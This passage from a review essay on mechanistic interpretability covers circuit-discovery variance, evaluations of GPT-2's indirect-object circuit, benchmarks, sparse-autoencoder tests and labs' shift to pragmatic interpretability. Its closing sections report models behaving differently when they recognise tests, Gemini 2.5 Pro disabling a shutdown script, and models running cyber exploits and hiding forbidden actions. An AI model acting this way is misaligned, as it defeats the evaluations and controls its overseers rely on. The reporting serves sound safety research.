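Two circuits of 200 edges that share 100 have a Jaccard index of 100/300, or 0.33. Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and searched for a circuit again in each sample. They also paraphrased prompts and changed the settings. Nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. The effect of an edge varied widely from one prompt to the next even when they calculated it exactly, and fast approximations such as attribution patching added more error.

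Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error, and better methods reduce it. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that repeated searches agreed more as the number of images rose from 8 to 128. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) offers a search method that gives more stable circuits from resampled data without making them less faithful. The paper also found that differently worded templates for the same task activate different circuits, so averaging over the templates mixes several mechanisms, however much data is used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports circuits for 100 image classes that overlapped by more than 0.95 across 40 runs with different random seeds. But stable results can still be wrong, as with guided backpropagation, whose maps were very stable because they depended little on the network.

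Larger samples also can't settle disagreements about method. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Mahale registered the analysis in advance and wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule, and the median Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits was 0.04.

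To find out whether such evidence could support the technical documents that the European Union's AI Act requires, Mahale used a fixed program to translate each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Fixing the measure used to evaluate circuits, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59%. Changing which prompts were sampled made almost no difference to the statements.

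When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, statements from the discovered circuits disagreed 27% of the time and those from random circuits 42%. The search therefore did better than chance, but two analysts still could not rely on reaching the same conclusion. An initial comparison that also paired circuits of different sizes had made the discovered ones look worse than chance, because statements from random circuits of the same sizes disagreed only 68% of the time. That rate was low because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component of the model, so all such circuits yield the same statement.

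These figures come from one model and one task, and one of the four evaluation measures produced over half of the surviving circuits. They also count some expected differences as disagreement, because different kinds of ablation test different things and should not always give the same circuit.

Different edges might also perform the same function, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it varied the inputs. Mahale tested this and found that the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences were harmless in *CircuitSteer* (2026), which built steering directions from circuits of learned features in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits from two samples of data had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for flattery, yet the resulting directions had cosine similarities of about 0.90 and 0.97 and changed the model's behaviour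 by similar amounts. The method averages over many features, so the exact edges matter little for steering, though they matter much more for a claim that a particular edge is part of the mechanism.

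## One circuit judged by several standards

Researchers have tested the indirect object identification circuit against nearly all the borrowed standards, so the results show where the standards disagree. The circuit is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

| Question | Published result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
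| Do the heads respond selectively? | Name movers copy nearly any name they attend to | To a step, but not to the task |
| Does removing heads hurt? | Removing all three name movers costs 5% | Often very little |
| Does the circuit alone restore the output? | Scores range from 64% to well over 100% | Mostly, depending on the ablation |
| Does it make the model's mistakes? | It reproduces 15% of them under mean ablation | Mostly not |
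| Does the stated algorithm hold? | GPT-2 is right on 89% of prompts where the algorithm has no answer | Not beyond the original prompts |
| Does it beat random circuits? | It is more faithful than most, even those with 90% of the model's edges | Yes |
| Is there a sparser description? | About 20% of its edges can go | Yes |

### Selective for a step, not for the task

The heads look very selective when judged by the operation they perform. The negative name movers, for example, lower the score of the name they attend to in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also found that the duplicate token heads still attended to the earlier copy of a repeated word in sequences of random words. These heads therefore seem to detect repetition in general, whether or not the text contains an indirect object.

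*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) looked for the same kinds of head in a second task, naming the colour of an object described in the prompt. The S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name in the original task, had little useful effect there. Their signal was present but spread over all the plausible colour words instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. The paper suggests this is because no colour word had been repeated. A head can be selective for a step and still take part in many tasks, or be active in a task without helping. This is also why the circuit can pass a selectivity test even though Li and Subramani find that circuits are hardly specific to their tasks.

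### Two tests of minimality

Two groups asked whether the circuit contains parts it doesn't need, and they reached opposite answers. Wang and colleagues counted a head v as necessary if they could find some set K of other heads for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

was large, where F is the average logit difference that circuit C produces. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. Shi and colleagues instead removed edges from the intact circuit, and found that about 20% of them could go without making it less faithful.

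The classifier with the score max(face, fur) shows how both can be right. Removing the fur pathway from the intact classifier changes nothing, so fur looks unnecessary. But if K is the face pathway, removing fur as well lowers the score from 1 to 0, so fur passes the first test. That test finds parts that are needed under some conditions, which suits a researcher who wants the whole mechanism, including its backups. A researcher who wants the shortest description of normal operation would instead remove edges from the intact circuit. The results can also differ because one group removed heads and the other removed edges, and a necessary head can have unnecessary edges. The first test is lenient, however, because the researchers could choose K separately for each head and 1% is a low threshold.

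### Faithful on average

The best-known score for the circuit, 87%, comes from replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the measurement with small changes. Using activations from a single other prompt instead of averages gave lower scores. Ablating edges at specific words, rather than whole heads, gave a median score well over 100%, which is worrying because this version best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about how the heads are connected.

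A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before computing a percentage or compute a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98%. But the percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. On real prompts, the middle half of the percentages spanned up to 50 points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a circuit faithful over a whole task is also faithful, to the same tolerance, on any particular prompt. The circuit in the two-prompt example is a counterexample if faithfulness means that the averages match.

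In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at the prompts on which GPT-2 prefers the wrong name. With mean ablation, the circuit scored 96% on their measure of faithfulness and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. With activations from another prompt instead, the circuit matched 40.6% of the model's errors, but its faithfulness fell to 64% and its agreement on correct answers to 91.2%. Some of the apparent improvement on errors may come from the circuit making more mistakes.

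Errors are so rare that they barely affect an average. In one test set GPT-2 made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 more than 99% of the time and reproduce none of its errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for missing parts and added 63 combinations of a head and a word position to the circuit. The share of errors reproduced on this test set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. By these figures, the larger circuit reproduced about 137 more errors and matched about 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement barely changed. Random additions of the same size did less well, which is good evidence that the original circuit lacks parts that influence GPT-2's choices.

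### When both names are repeated

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attributed to the circuit discards any name that appears twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts on which this can't work. They added a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names appear twice and the algorithm discards both. GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" on about 89% of such prompts, and the circuit did even better:

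| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. The circuit's only route from the prompt to the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John". The ablation replaces all other routes with averages, so these heads can detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. The S-inhibition heads then reliably turn the name movers away from "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names. The circuit's high score on these prompts is therefore an artefact of the test and can't be explained as the answer to a different question.

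The heads generalized better than the algorithm. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two kinds of prompt and found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% overlap in edges. The new edges came from the extra words in the prompts.

Interchange interventions test a narrower claim about what the four S-inhibition heads pass on. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a small causal model with two variables, the identity and position of the repeated name. The causal model predicts GPT-2's logit difference after a swap of either variable. Swapping whole heads gave a mean squared error of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Swapping directions found by distributed alignment search lowered the errors to 2.20 and 2.08, so the heads carry two signals that researchers can partly separate. But an error of 2.2 means predictions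 typically miss by about 1.5, which is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on similar prompts.

The label "position" was also imprecise. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the signal records whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and". In "Mary and John", the second name is also the one after "and", so swapping the names can't show which property the heads use. The researchers formed their hypothesis by examining learned features, then tested it by changing the prompts while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and". Patching had found the signal, and sparse description, another borrowed method, helped to identify it.

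### Paying for a smaller circuit

The circuit easily beats random ones, but this only rules out the possibility that any similar collection of edges would work. It doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest or the only good one.

How small a circuit can be depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that faithfulness on this task levelled off after 85–90% in its standard model, and closing the remaining gap took a much larger circuit. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) made the circuit smaller by changing the model. His program repeatedly removes the weakest edges and trains a small addition to the weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original outputs. This gave a circuit of 24 heads, 17 of which already had documented roles. A search of the unchanged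 model needed 61 heads for the same accuracy, including 36 without documented roles. The smaller circuit is much easier to check exhaustively, but the training may have moved some of the computation. Senthil Kumar describes the circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

### Mediation as a shared language

Most of these disagreements would be easier to see if researchers described their tests in the same terms. The 2024 survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* proposes using the terms of causal mediation. A mediator is anything researchers intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction or a whole layer. In each study, researchers choose a type of mediator and a way to search for the ones that matter. The 26 heads, the edges between them and the signal about "and" are then mediators of the same effect at different levels of detail.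 The survey also recommends comparing types of mediator by how easily people can understand them and how much computation it takes to find them.

This vocabulary describes ablation, patching and interchange well, but it is less useful for tests that don't intervene, such as selectivity. It also doesn't determine how to interpret an effect. Removing the name movers causes only a 5% drop because backup heads replace them, but removing heads that do very little could cause the same drop.

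Some researchers would drop the causal part. In 2025, Bordt and colleagues proposed treating explanations as descriptive statistics of the function a network computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for questions about what a network does without intervention, but objects that a claim such as "this head carries out this step" is about interventions and needs causal evidence. That objection is convincing for circuits, because nearly every claim about this circuit concerns what would happen if some head behaved differently.

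### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a broader framework, in which an explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the network. Researchers have to specify three things: a distribution μ over queries, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of error. An explanation e then has the expected error

L(e) = average over queries q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

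and the best explanation is the admissible one with the smallest L. If even that one has a large error, no explanation of the permitted kind is adequate. If several tie, the queries can't identify a single explanation.

The framework shows which results about the name circuit address different questions. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test allows sets of heads as explanations and measures the gap between average logit differences. Their smaller circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, does better if the only query is how the intact circuit performs, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, but the larger circuit does better if the queries also include what happens when random heads are removed. Zhang and colleagues changed the measure of error from a gap between averages to agreement on individual mistakes. Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts.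 The study of learned features allowed finer-grained explanations than sets of heads.

Several existing scores are special cases of this framework. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the queries are swaps and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The framework also requires error bars and null models, which papers that report this accuracy often omit.

But the framework leaves the choice of queries to researchers, who could choose a task on which a favoured explanation wins. The paper's only safeguard is that they have to report the choice. The framework also excludes exploratory work and studies of what people understand from an explanation. Some realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. The paper argues that they too need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others expect better methods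 to remove the problem, but the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, were themselves statistical. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither provides evidence that singles out one explanation of GPT-2.

### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark takes a more practical approach, fixing the prompts, the counterfactual inputs and the scoring so that methods compete on equal terms. It covers four main tasks, including this one, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the parts that help a model succeed and finding all the parts that affect its answer. They therefore split it into two scores. Let f(k) be the share of the model's performance recovered by a circuit containing a fraction k of its edges. Then

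CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2, whereas a perfect match would score 1 and 0. A circuit that outperforms GPT-2 on repeated names would therefore score better than a perfect match on CPR but worse on CMD.

A method that reproduces one model's outputs can fail to find the right parts in another. On the name task in GPT-2, patching every edge exactly did best, with a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The benchmark also includes a model trained to do the same task with a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. On this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exact patching scored 0.28, below the random baseline's 0.44, while the best method scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching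 on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time can miss how they work together.

The scores also give little weight to small circuits, which people most hope to understand. The integral counts every percentage point of edges equally, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as several leading methods on GPT-2. Small circuits can score poorly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a fast form of attribution to find a circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges. That circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person prompts used to find it and −0.62 on prompts with three people.

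Another criticism comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the benchmark's own data to study errors. On hard science questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges of Gemma-2-2B preserved 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Such gaps arise partly because wrong answers are often close calls, which a small change can flip. When the researchers compared wrong answers with equally close correct ones, the gaps often narrowed on the science questions but persisted on the name task.

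A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a given variable, such as the position of the repeated name. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. This fairly tests whether a dictionary contains a variable that researchers already have in mind, but not whether it can reveal one they had missed, as happened with "and". *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results on this part. The improvements are hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues proved that sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps can align a network with any algorithm for its task. The benchmark has some protection against this, since its private test for the name task uses names and objects absent from the public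 data, and a map that has memorised particular names should fail on new ones.

### Explanatory virtues

None of these proposals gives a reason to prefer one of two explanations that fit equally well. Philosophers of science have long discussed such reasons, which they call explanatory virtues, and in 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi applied them to interpretability. They drew on several accounts of good explanation, including Bayesian ones and Thomas Kuhn's, to assess qualities such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a complete list of GPT-2's weights could be used to answer every query correctly and still explain very little.

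These virtues conflict, and researchers have not agreed how to weigh them. The algorithm that discards repeated names is the simplest account of the name task, but it fails when both names are repeated. The 26 heads with 63 additions explain many more of GPT-2's errors but are much harder to hold in mind. An account based on general steps, such as copying and detecting repetition, unifies this task with others but predicts less about each one.

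*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts using the virtues to rule out some explanations or to treat some as more probable in advance, but objects that they often don't narrow the choice to one. When Méloux and colleagues selected circuits for both faithfulness and minimality, they still found many that were incompatible with each other.

There may also be no simple circuit to find. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied Wang and colleagues' three criteria to a model that learns labels from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label, whereas a random set of about the same size did hardly better than no heads. With 189 heads, the circuit outperformed the intact model. The paper describes this circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but not sparse. Barez and colleagues have since proposed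 another framework, with five dimensions of evaluation.

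## What borrowing saved, what it cost, and the turn to practical tests

### What the dates can show

Nobody can rerun the history of interpretability without its borrowed methods, so the evidence that they saved time consists mostly of dates.

| What researchers borrowed | At home | On networks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect effects | 1992 and 2001 | 2020 |
| Constructive abstraction | 2019 | 2021 |
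| Sparse coding | 1996 | 2023, for language model activations |
| Warning: uncorrected tests find brain activity in a dead salmon | 2009 | 2025 |
| Warning: lesions mislead even in a chip that engineers understand | 2017 | 2026, for circuits of different tasks |
| Warning: random representations can score well | 2018, for probes | 2025, for sparse autoencoders |

A long gap isn't necessarily lost time, since nobody needed a theory of mediation inside language models before there were language models worth studying. The time researchers took once they had the problem is more informative, and by that measure causal inference helped a great deal. Vig and colleagues did not have to work out what "the effect of a neuron" should mean, because Pearl had already separated direct from indirect effects. He had also defined effects along a single path, which Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 two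 years after Vig and colleagues' work. Someone would probably have thought of copying activations anyway, but specialists in causation had needed nine years to get from the first definition of a direct effect to the general definitions.

Sparse coding is a more ambiguous case, because interpretability researchers borrowed it quickly if we count from 2022, but about six years late if we count from 2017. In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues described the search for a network's features as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. About a year later two groups had working autoencoders, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had trained one on GPT-4. But the neuron that responds to cats and cars was already known in 2017, and by then language researchers had twice used sparse coding to make word embeddings easier to interpret. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists a series of further papers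 on sparse codes for language from 2018 onwards.

The method also came with its own measure of progress, the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 trying to lower this error in sparse autoencoders. But a small error doesn't show that a learned dictionary has the right features. Looking back on this work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) ask what a lower but non-zero error means and how anyone would use it to learn what the autoencoder can do. They think they could have progressed much faster with a different measure.

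### Warnings that had to arrive more than once

Interpretability researchers already knew of most of the late warnings. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on randomised networks in 2018, and Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels in 2019. Bricken and colleagues compared their first autoencoder with one trained on a random model. But researchers only ran that test systematically on larger models two years later, after a great deal of work had gone into sparse autoencoders. They seem to have remembered each warning as a fact about one method, and so had to rediscover it for every new method.

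Neuroscientists were also slow to find the faults in their methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2006 warning about reverse inference, the step from "this region is active" to "this person is afraid", which fails because a region serves many functions. It also cites work from 2013 on small samples and from 2016 on standard software that produced too many false positives. Neuroscientists were still finding faults a decade after the first of these warnings, so interpretability researchers could not have adopted a finished set of rules in 2018, but they could have adopted the suspicion. Reverse inference has a close counterpart in neural networks, where someone sees a feature labelled "deception" become active and concludes that the model is deceiving, although the same feature might respond to a novel about a con man.

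### Two communities and one word

Some of the delay had social causes, which Saphra and Wiegreffe trace through four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, it describes work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. More broadly, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to whatever a particular community produces, or to all interpretability research.

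Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most machine learning work was on image classification and most interpretability work used saliency maps. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the use of those maps, which was a real distinction in computer vision. In 2021 his group turned to language models. Language researchers had been studying the internals of such models since about 2016, using probes, attention maps and lesions of single neurons. They had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, added a conference track on the subject.

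The newcomers often came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that understanding language models could reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and its members were often unaware of earlier work. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who now leads DeepMind's interpretability team, credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' paper of that year, although Vig and colleagues had used it in 2020. He also counted patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded Meng and colleagues' editing method, which relies on patching.

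In 2023 language researchers began to complain publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Other critics say that work in explainable AI and causal discovery was neglected too. They argue that the new label set its users apart from older explanation methods with known weaknesses, and that the new methods then had the same weaknesses.

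The charge is fair for probes, patching and sparse codes, where the precedents were close and easy to find. It is weaker for causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues took up within two years of the formal theory. Some of the work was also new. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with moving from single attention heads to how pairs of heads work together, and with much of the field's current popularity and funding. Nanda has conceded that his community made an effort to publish in general machine learning conferences but not in specialised language venues. The ACL's restrictions on preprints, which it has since lifted, partly excuse this.

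Saphra and Wiegreffe report that in 2020, over three times as many papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. This fits their account of why vision researchers overlooked work on language. Citation counts could also show how much neuroscience, signal processing and statistics influenced interpretability, but this one doesn't cover those fields, so the case for their influence rests on individual papers and their dates.

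### Three tests against simple methods

In early 2025 three groups tested whether sparse autoencoders help with tasks that people want done, a question that applied whichever borrowed standard researchers used. Each group compared them with baselines, which are simpler methods for the same task.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used probing as the test. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another, and worked mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For an autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a linear classifier to them. The five baselines, which included an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network, used the model's activations directly.

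With so many methods and tasks, an autoencoder probe will sometimes win by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task as someone would have to in practice, before seeing the final test. They picked the method that scored best on one set of examples and then scored it on another. They did this first with only the baselines available and then with autoencoder probes added. Suppose a baseline scores 0.90 on both sets, and an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the first and 0.88 on the second. Adding the probe then lowers the final score by 0.02, because the probe is chosen for its higher score on the first set.

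With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to do better in hard conditions, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful entries should overfit less. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half the labels at random. None of these conditions gave autoencoders a meaningful average advantage. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as by being in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

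The labels on the entries hinted at one reason. A probe for the phrase "living room" used an entry for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects related to scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the entries by relevance and the researchers kept only the best of eight, the score rose by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An interpretable probe is therefore easier to repair, though the improvement here was small. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), the researchers say that they had wanted autoencoders to outperform other methods, but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

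In March 2025 the DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported a narrower test that was more directly relevant to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, using 4,046 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying). They tested the probes on 3,850 other prompts with jailbreaks not used in training. They also included requests that only look harmful, such as one that asks how many words a dangerous question contains.

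An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe that used one dictionary entry could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 entries could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds, or 0.039 with the extra training. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered for the task, and a test on familiar kinds of prompt alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

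The autoencoder did expose a flaw in the data that the linear probe had not. One of its best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues cleaned the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, and they admit that this slightly favours the baseline. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

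Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the published labels of autoencoder entries. A language model wrote examples of each concept for the methods that needed them. A judge, also a language model, then rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (r) and its fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

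score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

or 0 if any rating was 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent passage about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question gets 2, 0 and 2, and therefore scores 0.

For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference between average activations, which researchers often use for steering. It needed only 144 examples. Autoencoders did worse than this method on both tasks, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels.

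Those labels may have been part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the entries using supervised examples and got close to the performance of LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute and that *AxBench* had used for comparison. This is good evidence that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than the first test had found. But the method needs examples of the concept, and much of the reason for using an autoencoder is that nobody has to supply them in advance. Prompting had also beaten LoRA in the original comparison.

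These results are strong evidence against choosing an autoencoder when a linear probe would do, but much weaker evidence about whether the model has sparse features, as the theory behind autoencoders assumes. Smith and colleagues had predicted that a probe built from a few real concepts would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. After the tests, they doubted that prediction, because a perfect dictionary might contain an entry for question marks as readily as one for danger. Harmful intent might also not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

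### DeepMind and Anthropic change course

After these results the DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". Under this approach, a project should begin with a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI. Researchers then choose a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and would show progress towards that goal. They should try simple methods first and use complicated ones only for problems that the simple ones can't solve. Curiosity may still guide a project, but after about two weeks the team checks whether the findings help with any proxy task.

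Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted this steering vector from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

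Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and test a change to the prompt, without examining the model's internals. DeepMind's researchers did this to study a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

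Anthropic's team followed a year later, for partly different reasons. Its long-term aim had been to break networks into interpretable components and explain how these interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a shift towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other models had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model's written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

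Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. One tool for this translation is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method keeps the borrowed idea of compressing and rebuilding an activation, but replaces the sparse list with ordinary sentences. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Anthropic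 now builds monitors on tools of this kind, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Work on the older programme continued after the two changes in direction. Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. But Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers can read most neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on an Anthropic blog ten days before Lindsey's update, gave supporting evidence.

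### Usefulness and truth

The best argument for judging explanations by their usefulness is that researchers fool themselves easily, and a task with a clear score makes this harder. Smith and colleagues doubt that a language model has a list of true features to check a dictionary against. A rough explanation may also be good enough to debug a failure or detect deception. A practical test can be broad. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Success requires some understanding of the model, although Nanda and colleagues note that the teams could make some progress by searching the training data for suspicious documents.

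Critics reply that judging methods by a score also determines which work survives. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods carry extra burdens yet must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the work that beats the baseline survives whether or not it produced any understanding. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect and doesn't show which part of an activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Those checks are sensible for the cases they cover, but a monitor that reads millions of activations can't repeat them every time.

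A reader of DeepMind's post objected more broadly that nobody could have identified the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, least of all within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to pursue it. They argue only that too many researchers already prefer it, which they find hard to measure.

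Usefulness is a sound criterion for choosing between tools but a weaker test of explanations. An intervention can work for the wrong reason, as the successful edits by Hase and colleagues and by Wang and Veitch showed. Similarly, the near-perfect probe for harmful intent could be a valuable monitor even if the model has no single representation of harmful intent, but then nobody would know when to expect the monitor to fail.

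For some tasks, researchers can't put off asking whether an interpretation is true. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8% score on the alignment test matters because it seems to show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Nanda and colleagues consider it unlikely but possible that the steering vector itself contained something related to misbehaviour, and that subtracting it caused the behaviour it appeared to uncover. The score would be 8% in either case, so researchers have to find out what the vector represents to tell which explanation is right.
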